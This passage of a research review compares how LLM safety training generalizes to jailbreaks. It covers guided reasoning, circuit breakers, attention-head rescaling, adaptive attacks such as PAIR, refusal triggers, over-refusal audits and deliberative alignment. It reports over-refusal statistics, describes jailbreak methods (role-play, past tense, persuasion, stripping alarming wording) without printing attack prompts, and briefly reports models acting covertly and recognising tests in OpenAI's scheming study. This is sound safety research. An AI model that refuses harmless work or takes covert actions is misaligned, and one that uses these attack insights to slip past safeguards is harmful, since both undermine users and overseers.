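The left side is the error of model *M* on the new attacks, measured here by attack success rate. The first term on the right is its error on the kind of request it trained on. The second term, *d*, is the distance between the two kinds of request in the model's *internal representations*, the long lists of numbers it computes from a text before choosing the next token. It has the subscript *M* because training changes these representations. The last term, λ, is the error that would remain even for the best model of this type. It would be large if the two kinds of request called for different responses, as when a question about the past really is about history.

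The 8B model with plain refusals failed on 92% of persuasive requests and 3.5% of direct ones, so *d* and λ together must account for at least 88.5 points. For role-play templates, that minimum was 24 points with the small training set and 42 with the large one. The extra data reduced the first term by 4 points, as intended, but the minimum for the other two rose by 18.

This arithmetic can't show that distance causes the failures. The inequality only sets an upper limit, so a model could have a large *d* and still refuse everything. Wang and colleagues also judged *d* by eye and didn't measure it. They reduced the representations from the model's 22nd layer to two dimensions and plotted them. In the model with plain refusals, direct harmful requests formed a group far from the harmless ones, but disguised requests lay outside that group, among the harmless ones. After guided reasoning, almost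 all the disguised requests were clearly separate from the harmless ones and closer to the direct harmful ones. Plots of three other layers looked similar.

The plots fit the idea that plain refusals taught the model a shortcut that works only on familiar requests. But a two-dimensional plot discards most of the representation, and groups that overlap in it may be easy to separate in the dimensions it leaves out. Separation also isn't enough to prevent jailbreaks. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that jailbreaks, refused requests and harmless requests were clearly separable inside three models that take images as well as text, yet the jailbreaks still worked.

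### Does the model already know enough?

Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a model trained on plain refusals already has enough knowledge about safety and merely fails to use it on unfamiliar attacks. To test this, they sampled *N* answers to each attack, with some randomness, and counted the attack as failed if the judge found at least one of them safe. Success rates on the 8B model fell sharply:

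| Attack | One answer, no randomness | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play templates | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5% |
| Pretended cipher | 58% | 34% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 64% | 32% |

The counting rule makes a fall almost inevitable. If each answer has a chance *r* of being safe, and the answers are independent, the attack succeeds only when all *N* are harmful:

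success rate = (1 − r)^N

For any *r* above zero, this falls towards zero as *N* grows.

| Chance of a safe answer, r | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 53% | 28% |
| 5% | 95% | 66% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A model that gives harmful help 95 times out of 100 would thus have an attack success rate of about 4% at *N* = 64. In real use, an attacker who was refused would only have to ask again. The usual calculation for retries counts the attacker's best result among several answers, but this one counts the defender's.

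The rule also makes the judge's mistakes look like safety. If every answer were harmful but the judge had an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the measured success rate at *N* = 64 would again be about 4%. The real effect should be smaller, because a judge's mistakes on similar answers are likely to be related, but some of the fall in the success rate may still come from these mistakes. Random sampling will also produce some confused or useless answers, which a judge could reasonably label safe even though the model didn't recognise any harm.

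The measurements show that the attacks differ a lot in strength. Persuasive requests had a 64% attack success rate at *N* = 8. If they all had the same chance of getting a safe answer, that chance would be about 5% per sample, and fewer than 3% of the requests would still have no safe answer after 64 samples. In fact, 32% had none. For many of those requests, the chance of a safe answer was probably around 1% or less, which is hard to describe as sufficient knowledge.

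The results still support a weaker but useful finding, that the model could sometimes refuse under most of the attacks. Reinforcement learning could build on those refusals, as Wang and colleagues suggest for a next step. To test whether the refusals reflect knowledge of harm, researchers could put harmless requests into the same disguises. If the model refused those just as often, its refusals would be little better than chance at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

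The paper's trials with parts of the guidelines removed offer some better evidence. On the small training set, a model trained with step-by-step reasoning alone failed on 30% of role-play templates, hardly better than the 31.5% for one trained on plain refusals. Adding self-criticism cut this to 11%, and making the model consult its safety scores before answering cut it to 4.5%. In one example, the model with self-criticism but without this last step gave its own draft a safety score of 0 and then sent the harmful answer anyway, so at least in that case the failure came after the model had detected the harm.

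However, Llama may have learned that recognition from GPT-4o's examples. The trained 8B model failed on 17% of past-tense questions when GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, 43% when Qwen2.5 72B wrote it, and 64% when a 32B model from DeepSeek wrote it. With DeepSeek's reasoning, it also failed on 18% of direct requests, a higher rate than after training on plain refusals. The choice of teacher model should matter less if the training only drew out an ability Llama already had. Some teacher models may also have written reasoning too inconsistent to learn from.

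### Training below the level of words

Some methods act on the model's internal representations. *Representation rerouting*, also called circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal state shifts away from what it would normally be when it starts to process or produce harmful content, but stays the same on ordinary text. *Latent adversarial training* disturbs the model's internal state to bring out harmful answers and trains the model to refuse despite the disturbance. Both might transfer well to new attacks because they depend less on how a request is worded.

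Wang and colleagues compared released models trained in these two ways with their own method, all starting from Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model:

| Test | Meta's chat model | Guided reasoning | Representation rerouting | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Role-play templates | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Pretended cipher | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 21% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
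| Persuasion | 32% | 26% | 4% | 2% |

The two representation methods did much better on the hardest attacks. Some of the advantage of rerouting may be luck, because when Wang and colleagues retrained it themselves with the original code, it failed on 13% of past-tense questions and 12% of persuasive requests. Combining it with guided reasoning brought these down to 3% and 8%. Latent adversarial training made the model more reluctant in general. It scored 80% on a test of over-refusal where higher is better, compared with 95% for Meta's model and 92% for guided reasoning. (Rerouting scored 99%, but its training data had included the test.)

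A newer defence leaves all the original weights alone. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, adjust a model's *attention heads*, the parts that pass information between different positions in a text. Their method picks 20% of the heads and multiplies each one's output by a factor

α = 5^tanh(s)

where *s* is a score that the method learns to calculate from the text the head is reading. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the factor can shrink a head's output to a fifth or enlarge it up to five times.

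In one version, Obidov and colleagues trained the defence on only 15 harmful requests, none of them disguised, and 15 harmless ones. They tested it on five chat models from 2023 to 2025, using 2,115 harmful prompts that covered plain requests and eight kinds of attack. On average, the models rejected 96.4% of the harmful prompts and still answered 98.5% of ordinary requests. Without the defence, they rejected 71% of the harmful prompts, so the attack success rate fell from about 29% to 3.6%. The 3.6% is close to the limit of what the judge could measure, because the judge disagreed with a human annotator on 3.9% of harmful prompts. The researchers had used examples of two attack types when choosing the method's settings, so the attacks weren't all completely new to it.

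Also training on disguised attacks raised the rejection rate only slightly, to 96.6%. That 15 plain requests were enough here counts against the view that plain refusals inevitably teach a shortcut. However, these five models could already refuse, whereas Wang and colleagues' base models had to learn to refuse from scratch. Obidov and colleagues used each model's own refusals as the training targets, and the small adjustment seems to have extended that behaviour to more requests.

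Models given ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples that included disguised attacks rejected almost as many harmful prompts, 96.1%, but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary requests. The benefit in *AttentionSwitch* therefore seems to come more from limiting what training can change than from the choice of examples. Training on attacks can also backfire. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that leave a harmful text unfinished for the model to continue. After safety training on three types of unfinished text, Qwen3 became more vulnerable to most of the types it hadn't seen.

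### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A *static* test reuses a fixed set of attacks, often written earlier for another model. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker knows the defence and keeps changing the attack based on the results. The disguised requests in Wang and colleagues' main comparisons are all static, but the team also ran PAIR, an attack in which a second language model uses the target's answers to rewrite the request. They allowed about 60 attempts for each of 50 requests. PAIR succeeded on 96% of requests to the 8B model with plain refusals and 68% of requests to the version with guided reasoning, which had failed on at most 44% of the static attacks.

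The researchers then found that most of the successful PAIR attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios, so they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to stay alert in virtual situations. The success rate against the reasoning model dropped to 14%. The same sentence did not help the 8B model with plain refusals, so guided reasoning apparently made the model better at using new advice. Still, the researchers were adapting the defence to a known attack, which is easier than resisting one that nobody has studied yet.

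The comparison with representation rerouting and latent adversarial training doesn't include PAIR, so its near-zero rates apply only to static attacks. The paper that introduced rerouting, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), reports high reliability against unseen attacks, including some that search automatically for a working prompt. Its settings came from tests on static attacks. Outside researchers soon found weaknesses in the defence. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) mentions that evaluators had got past it with simple jailbreaks written by hand, and concludes that the original assessment may have been too favourable.

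In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put 12 published defences, including rerouting, through much harder tests. They chose attacks to suit each defence, using several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 proved robust. Two of the defences add wording to the prompt to protect models from instructions hidden in the material they read. Attack success rates against these two rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones.

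Those rates aren't comparable with the single-attempt figures for static attacks, because Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large amounts of computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much computing that would take. A defence that forces attackers to run a long search still protects against people who copy a template from a website.

Results also depend on what the attacker can change. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tests several defences against attackers who directly alter the numbers that represent a prompt's words, rather than the words themselves. With no restrictions, these attacks essentially always succeeded against every defence. The researchers had to limit the attacker to a small share of the numbers, such as 112 of the 3,584 for each token in Gemma 2 9B, to compare the defences usefully. Only someone with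 a copy of the model can attack it this way, so the finding matters most for open-weight models.

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks by running two automated methods directly against the defended models. One was PAIR, and the other uses a computer to optimise strings of characters. The models rejected 85.2% of these attacks on average. The version trained only on plain requests had rejected about 94.7% of static attacks of the same two kinds, so adapting the attacks raised their success rate from roughly 5% to 15%. The defence still helped considerably, since the same attacks had succeeded about 41% of the time on the undefended models.

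Nasr and colleagues recommend redesigning general-purpose attacks for the defence being tested, but neither attack here was designed to exploit the way *AttentionSwitch* rescales attention heads. An attack that did exploit it would probably succeed more than 15% of the time.

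## Cue words: harmless requests refused and disguised harm missed

The shared cues that a model can learn from plain refusals may include wording unrelated to harm. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to find that wording. They call it a *refusal trigger*, the harmless language left in a training request after the harmful parts are removed.

### Where refusal triggers come from

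Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests in a safety training dataset into harmless ones. For each request, GPT-4o first listed the harmless events, then wrote a harmless version that kept them. For example, a request about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a question about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. To check each new version, they asked GPT-4o to answer it and repeated the edit if it refused.

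Harmless words can become triggers for refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "explain the steps" appears in 100 refused requests and in only 10 of 20,000 ordinary ones. About 91% of the training requests with that phrase then end in a refusal, so the model can lower its loss by associating the phrase with refusal, just as it can with "steal".

Xue and colleagues tested this on an "uncensored" community version of Llama 3 8B, which answers most harmful requests. It refused 4% of the triggers before safety training and 71% afterwards, even though the training data included ordinary conversations. The trained model refused 64% of the triggers when GPT-4o removed a detail from each, and 45% when GPT-4o rewrote them more freely. In a Llama 2 model trained only on refusals, the harmless requests that the model refused had internal representations closer to those of the triggers than the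 harmless requests it answered did.

Resemblance to a trigger can't explain every refusal, though. After training with generic ordinary conversations, the Llama 3 model also refused 96% of school maths problems, which don't resemble requests about burglary. It may have learned what the ordinary training examples looked like and refused almost everything else.

### Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

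The remedy changes only the harmless part of the training data. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions, with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers and paired with helpful answers. In the invented example, adding 100 harmless requests containing "explain the steps" would mean that only half the requests with that phrase were refused, so the phrase would no longer help the model predict a refusal, though "steal" still would.

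These are averages over five sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones:

| Model and training | Harmless refused: before | With Alpaca | With triggers | Harmful answered: before | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, supervised | 7% | 90% | 29% | 83% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, supervised | 4% | 67% | 28% | 86% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Llama 2, supervised | 14% | 57% | 22% | 49% | 7% | 12% |
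| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 7% | 35% | 16% | 83% | 3% | 13% |

(The Llama 2 model learned to refuse even after starting to comply, and its harmful requests came with the opening of a compliant answer already written.)

The trigger-based examples cut refusals of harmless requests by more than half in every case, while harmful answers rose by about 3 to 10 percentage points. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below their level before safety training, but their tables show this in only 2 of 20 comparisons. On JailbreakBench's harmless requests, for example, the repaired Qwen2.5 model refused 75%, compared with 6% before safety training. Xue and colleagues measured both kinds of error by searching for stock refusal phrases, a method that apparently overcounted harmful answers in the past-tense study.

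Alpaca is a rather weak comparison, since nobody would release a model that refuses most maths problems. In the past-tense repair, ordinary conversations alone had kept over-refusal to 6%. In a better test, Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from looser rewrites of the triggers. Refusals on one set of everyday requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while harmful answers on another set fell from 8% to about 4%. Harmless training examples evidently need to be close to the harmful ones to prevent over-refusal, but that closeness makes the model somewhat less safe.

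### The stock apology

The refusal itself can make the problem worse. Safety answers usually open with a stock phrase of apology and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the safety answers. They tested the models on direct harmful requests and on XSTest, a set of harmless requests in alarming words, each matched with a harmful one. Here are the results for two of the models, with harmful answers from one of the two harmful test sets:

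| Safety answers in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answered | Mistral 7B: harmless answered | Mistral 7B: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Apology only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Dropping the apology let the models answer many more harmless requests, but harmful answers also rose slightly. On four sets of harder requests, including jailbreaks, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained on the usual format (20% against 21% harmful answers for Llama).

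The apology's meaning seems to matter less than its consistent use. When Kim and Kim put a neutral thank-you in front of every reason, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest requests. The ordinary training examples lacked this opening, so the fixed phrase marked the safety data, and the first word of the model's answer determined which of the two kinds it would be. Using 15 different refusal phrases raised the rate to 55%, and moving a single phrase to the end of the answer raised it to 60%.

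Kim and Kim also trained five versions of the model, each with the apology only on requests containing a different word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). The "shoot" version answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons alone. The "steal" version answered 52% of those containing "steal", compared with 64%. The "money" version had the largest drop, from 60% to 36%, but all four other versions also fell to 42% on the "money" requests, so most of that drop wasn't specific to the word. Each test had only 50 requests.

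### Over-refusal in released models

Experiments this small exaggerate the problem. Kim and Kim's usual format left Llama 3.1 8B refusing or only partly answering 61% of the harmless XSTest requests, while Meta's own chat version of the same model refuses 3.8%. (Kim and Kim counted overcautious partial answers as refusals, which accounts for some of the gap.) The 3.8% comes from Al Hasan and Biswas, whose May 2026 audit used XSTest and OR-Bench, a much larger set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. Both sets also include harmful requests:

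| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Harmful answers, OR-Bench | Harmful answers, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4% | 9.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9% | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 0% | 29.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

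Later Llama models refused fewer harmless requests, and Qwen2.5 72B made almost no errors of either kind, so strong safety training doesn't have to produce over-refusal. The audit covered mostly older open-weight models, so it is a poor guide to today's leading chat products.

Individual refusals in the audit do look like reactions to single words. Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) on the grounds that it couldn't help harm "any living being". Names of social groups had a similar effect. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a collection about minority groups, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused a message whose writer expressed pride in being Jewish. But Airavata-7B, which refused about half of the harmless prompts in this collection, still gave harmful answers to 9% of the hostile prompts about mental disability.

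### Tests full of alarming words

A model that refuses because of alarming words will look safer than it is on a test full of them. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026), who work at the training-data supplier Labelbox, found this problem in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used public sets of harmful requests. Many of the requests openly state a criminal aim or add a wish not to get caught, which a real wrongdoer has little reason to type. Many are also near-copies of each other. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were distinct, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems.

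Golchin and Wetter removed the near-copies and had GPT-5.1 rewrite the remaining requests without the alarming language, keeping the harmful aim and the details. They sent one rewrite of each request to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They used a third public set, StrongREJECT, as a check because they had not used it to design the method.

| Test set | Requests | Average success, original wording | Average success, one rewrite |
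|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

On AdvBench, the rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 2% to 83%, a large failure for a model that would have looked very safe on the original requests. This time, retries can't explain the increase.

Missing cue words may not explain all of it either. The rewrites could also move a request into an invented setting, such as a game, and fictional framing is itself a well-known jailbreak. Advice about an imaginary world might also be harmless in the real one. GPT-5.1, which was also the judge, rated nearly all the unsafe answers as usable in reality, but this is hard for a model to judge. Rewrites that changed the words but kept the setting would separate the two effects.

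The rewrites worked about equally well on open and closed models, so Golchin and Wetter suspect that companies' private safety data contain the same cues as the public sets. This is plausible, though the evidence is indirect.

### When wording and outcome disagree

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, varied wording and harm separately. Their benchmark, CB-Bench, has 150 groups of four requests. Each request combines a background sentence, which sounds either alarming or innocent, with a question whose answer would be either dangerous or harmless. The interesting cases are the ones where the two disagree:

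| Model | Innocent wording, dangerous answer: model answered | Alarming wording, harmless answer: model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 18% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 18% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (based on Llama) | 84% | 9% |

A model that judged requests by wording alone would get nearly all of these wrong. None of the 12 models did that badly, but they weren't much better than chance. If a model refused at random, its error rates on harmless and harmful requests would add up to about 100%, however often it refused. For these models, the sums range from 58% to 92%.

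Wu and colleagues blame both errors on weak reasoning about consequences. Their figures also suggest that models differ mainly in overall caution. Across the 12 models, the two error rates have a correlation of about −0.94, so models that make fewer errors of one kind tend to make more of the other. Al Hasan and Biswas found essentially no correlation in their audit, perhaps because most of the harmful requests were obvious enough that even less cautious models refused them. If so, extra caution would increase over-refusal and add little safety.

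Training models to reason about the consequences of an answer helped Mistral 7B more than Qwen2.5 7B. Wu and colleagues wrote 4,000 examples of this reasoning. After training on them, Mistral 7B answered 68% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 42% after training on safety answers without reasoning. A persuasion attack also succeeded less often, 23% of the time compared with 31%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the two kinds of training differed by only about two percentage points on each test.

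### Harms missing from the list

A taxonomy can't name every harm in advance, so it matters whether training on the listed categories also protects against unlisted ones. Testing this requires leaving whole categories out of the training data. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, using a version of Mistral 7B that had no safety training and gave harmful answers more than 90% of the time.

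Del Pinal and colleagues trained some copies of a model on 500 safety examples about harassment only, excluding any that also involved weapons. They trained other copies on 500 examples about illegal acts, excluding any that also involved misinformation. All the copies also trained on 500 ordinary examples. The researchers then tested each copy on the category excluded from its training and on harmful requests in general. Even the weakest of these narrowly trained models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model, though none was as safe as a matching model trained on a broad mixture of harms.

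This is good evidence that safety behaviour spreads beyond the listed categories, but it doesn't show that plain refusals would spread as well. A larger model had written the training answers by criticising and revising harmful drafts according to one of four ethical codes, so the answers included moral reasons. The main comparisons also count only harmful answers, so a model that had become reluctant to answer anything would score well.

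The choice of ethical code affected how far the training generalized. With broad training, a code based on virtue ethics produced the safest model. When the examples covered only harassment, a consequentialist code did best on harmful requests in general. A developer who compared codes only on the listed categories could therefore pick one that does worse on other harms.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from a different method, *steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal representations while the model is running. On Qwen3 8B, patterns built from seven harm categories raised the share of safe responses in seven other categories from 94.07% to 95.57%. That is 21 more safe responses out of 1,400, which removes about a quarter of the failures.

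The categories omitted in these experiments, such as weapons, terrorism and animal abuse, would have appeared many times in the model's original training documents. A harm from a new technology, such as the flaw in an app-controlled lock, could be much harder to recognise from examples of other harms.

### Shared signals inside the model

Research on models' internals offers a possible reason why safety training spreads. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. They averaged the difference in the model's representations for each of 11 harm categories, giving a vector v for each, and again for all categories together, giving a general harm direction *g* (scaled to length 1). Subtracting the general part leaves what is specific to the category:

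category remainder = v − (v · g) g

They then added these remainders to harmless requests. The remainders for hate and adult content made three models much more likely to say that the request could cause harm, while those for several other categories had little effect. A general signal therefore doesn't capture all the harm in every category, and recognizing an unlisted harm might depend partly on a signal that training on other categories never used.

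Even a strong harm signal doesn't always lead to a refusal. In Qwen2.5 7B, the hate remainder raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1% of the time. The illegal-activity remainder raised those judgements by only 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time.

The ability to write harmful text also seems to be partly shared between categories. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model produce harmful answers but matter little for ordinary ones. They scored each weight *W* by

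W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on a harmful answer. The score estimates how the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Removing no more than 0.001% of the weights, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers under strong jailbreaks. Weights chosen using malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though Orgad and colleagues had excluded requests that belonged to both the chosen category and the one they tested.

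That result comes from removing an ability, so it doesn't show that a model trained to refuse malware requests also learns to refuse hate speech. The altered models could still recognise and explain harm, but they refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

Other studies also find a gap between recognising harm and refusing to help with it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that refusals in OLMo, a fully open model, depend on a narrow harm signal, while the model's judgements of right and wrong draw on a wider set of moral representations. Such a model could judge an unlisted act to be wrong and still help with it. Models that read images can similarly help with listed harms that they appear to recognise. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related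 Representation Shift* notes that successful jailbreaks often drew answers containing safety warnings.

After safety training, a model can also begin to answer requests that it still represents as harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 138 models further trained on harmless customer-style data. The rate of harmful answers rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them, although simple classifiers could still identify harmful requests from the models' representations.

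## Training on written rules, on worked cases or on plain refusals

A model can represent a request as harmful and still help with it, so some developers train the model to write out what the user wants and compare it with a written policy before it answers. OpenAI introduced the best-known version, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models. Academic groups have since adapted it for smaller open models.

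### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) says that jailbreaks and over-refusal happen partly because earlier training made models answer instantly and infer the developer's standards from labelled examples instead of reading them. Even methods that start from written principles, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, used them only to help produce the labels.

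OpenAI's method has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model requests along with the written policy for each category of request. The model reasons about the policy and answers. A second model, which can also read the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and keeps the requests, the reasoning and the answers.
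3. It trains the model on these examples. The reasoning refers to a policy that is no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn what the policy says as well as how to apply it.
4. In reinforcement learning, the second model scores new answers against the policy.

People write the policy but don't have to write or label the worked answers. If the policy changes, OpenAI can generate new examples from the new text, though it still has to retrain the model.

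Step 3 uses the same loss as guided reasoning, −log p(T, y | x), but the reasoning *T* now includes pieces of the policy. The loss weights every token in *T* equally, so tokens that recite a rule count as much as tokens that work out whether it applies. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) identifies this equal weighting as a limitation of deliberative alignment and its successors.

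In OpenAI's published example, a user encodes a request for payment methods that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes it, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless XSTest requests. It also reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", but gives no figures for this in the announcement. The comparison can't show how much of o1's advantage came from the policy training, because o1 differed from the other models in many ways.

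The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in these tests were designed for models without this training, and expected new ones aimed at o1's reasoning. But a simple attack that wasn't designed for reasoning models had already worked. In the past-tense study, rewording requests in the past tense got harmful help from o1-preview on at least half of them within 20 attempts.

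OpenAI later used the method on a different problem, scheming. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, it trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against scheming before they acted. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

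Other kinds of training at OpenAI have had mixed success outside the training data. In 2026, OpenAI reported that adding a small amount of reinforcement learning on beneficial traits to an otherwise standard mixture improved behaviour broadly. But *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also from OpenAI, found that an earlier stage of training on "aligned documents" affected behaviour mainly on tests close to those documents. On tests of agents, the trained model was indistinguishable from one without this stage.

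### Rules and cases in the prompt

OpenAI developed deliberative alignment on strong reasoning models. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether detailed rules also help smaller open models, and whether worked cases would help more. They compare rules to statutes and cases to legal precedents. Suppose a teacher wants students to practise attacking a simple website that the class hosts. A rule against all cyberattack code would block the exercise, but a worked case could show the model why the choice of target matters.

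Jin and colleagues wrote detailed rules for twelve hazard categories. Their alternative was a short instruction to "reflect well on social norms and applicable law", along with a few worked cases. They first put each version in the prompt, without any training, and told the model to reason before deciding. They tested two Llama 3 chat models and Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model from 2024, on the StrongREJECT requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The attacks were PAIR and a persuasion attack that misrepresents the purpose of the request. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of attempts allowed for either. These are the attack success rates:

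| Model | Added to the prompt | Plain requests | PAIR | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Nothing | 0.6% | 44% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | Detailed rules | 2.6% | 78% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | Short rule and cases | 0.3% | 72% | 56% |
| Llama 3 70B | Nothing | 1.3% | 34% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | Detailed rules | 0.6% | 59% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Short rule and cases | 0% | 55% | 39% |
| Deepthought-8B | Nothing | 6.2% | 84% | 49% |
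| Deepthought-8B | Detailed rules | 1.6% | 56% | 27% |
| Deepthought-8B | Short rule and cases | 0.3% | 48% | 20% |

Detailed rules made the attacks more successful on both Llama models. Deepthought, which already reasons before it answers, became more resistant. The rules also made all three models less helpful on harmless XSTest requests, possibly by drawing attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs.

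Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of harms makes a model focus on the listed categories and neglect others. The shorter prompt did slightly better almost everywhere, which is consistent with this. But it also raised PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 44% to 72%, even though it contains no long list. The instruction to reason may be responsible, since both prompts include it and the Llama models weren't trained as reasoning models. A prompt that asked for reasoning without rules or cases would have tested this.

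The experiment also can't separate the value of cases from that of brevity, because the prompt with cases has much shorter rules. There is some evidence that brevity is enough. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which training on simple reasoning gave comparable safety.

### Three ways to answer the same 500 requests

For the second experiment, Jin and colleagues took 500 harmful requests from a public dataset and trained models on three sets of answers to them. The first set gave every request the same one-sentence refusal. For the second, the model wrote its own reasoning and answers with the detailed rules for the request's category in the prompt, and GPT-4o filtered the results. For the third, the model wrote them with the short rule and cases in the prompt instead. The trained models then answered without the rules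 or cases in the prompt. All the training was supervised, so the version with detailed rules is deliberative alignment without the reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training answers | Plain requests | PAIR | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No extra training | 0.6% | 44% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain refusals | 0% | 37% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Reasoning from detailed rules | 1.8% | 38% | 15% |
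| Llama 3 8B | Reasoning from cases | 0.3% | 30% | 12% |
| Deepthought-8B | No extra training | 6.2% | 84% | 49% |
| Deepthought-8B | Plain refusals | 0% | 51% | 6% |
| Deepthought-8B | Reasoning from detailed rules | 2.9% | 80% | 40% |
| Deepthought-8B | Reasoning from cases | 0.3% | 79% | 31% |

Training on worked cases beat training on detailed rules in every comparison, as Jin and colleagues emphasise, but the gap was only about one percentage point against PAIR on Deepthought. Training on plain refusals beat training on cases in five of the six comparisons. On Deepthought, it cut PAIR's success rate by 33 points, while training on reasoning from either cases or rules cut it by six at most.

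However, the models trained on plain refusals became much less helpful on harmless requests. Training on cases had a smaller effect, raising over-refusal on XSTest from 12.0% to 14.8% for Llama and from 11.2% to 13.4% for Deepthought.

All 500 training requests were harmful, and the paper describes no ordinary conversations mixed in with them, so the plain-refusal result is hard to interpret. A model that refuses almost anything will resist PAIR without recognising harm any better, so the 51% figure may overstate how well plain refusals work. A fairer test would have included ordinary conversations, which might have preserved more of the model's helpfulness, as in the past-tense repair.

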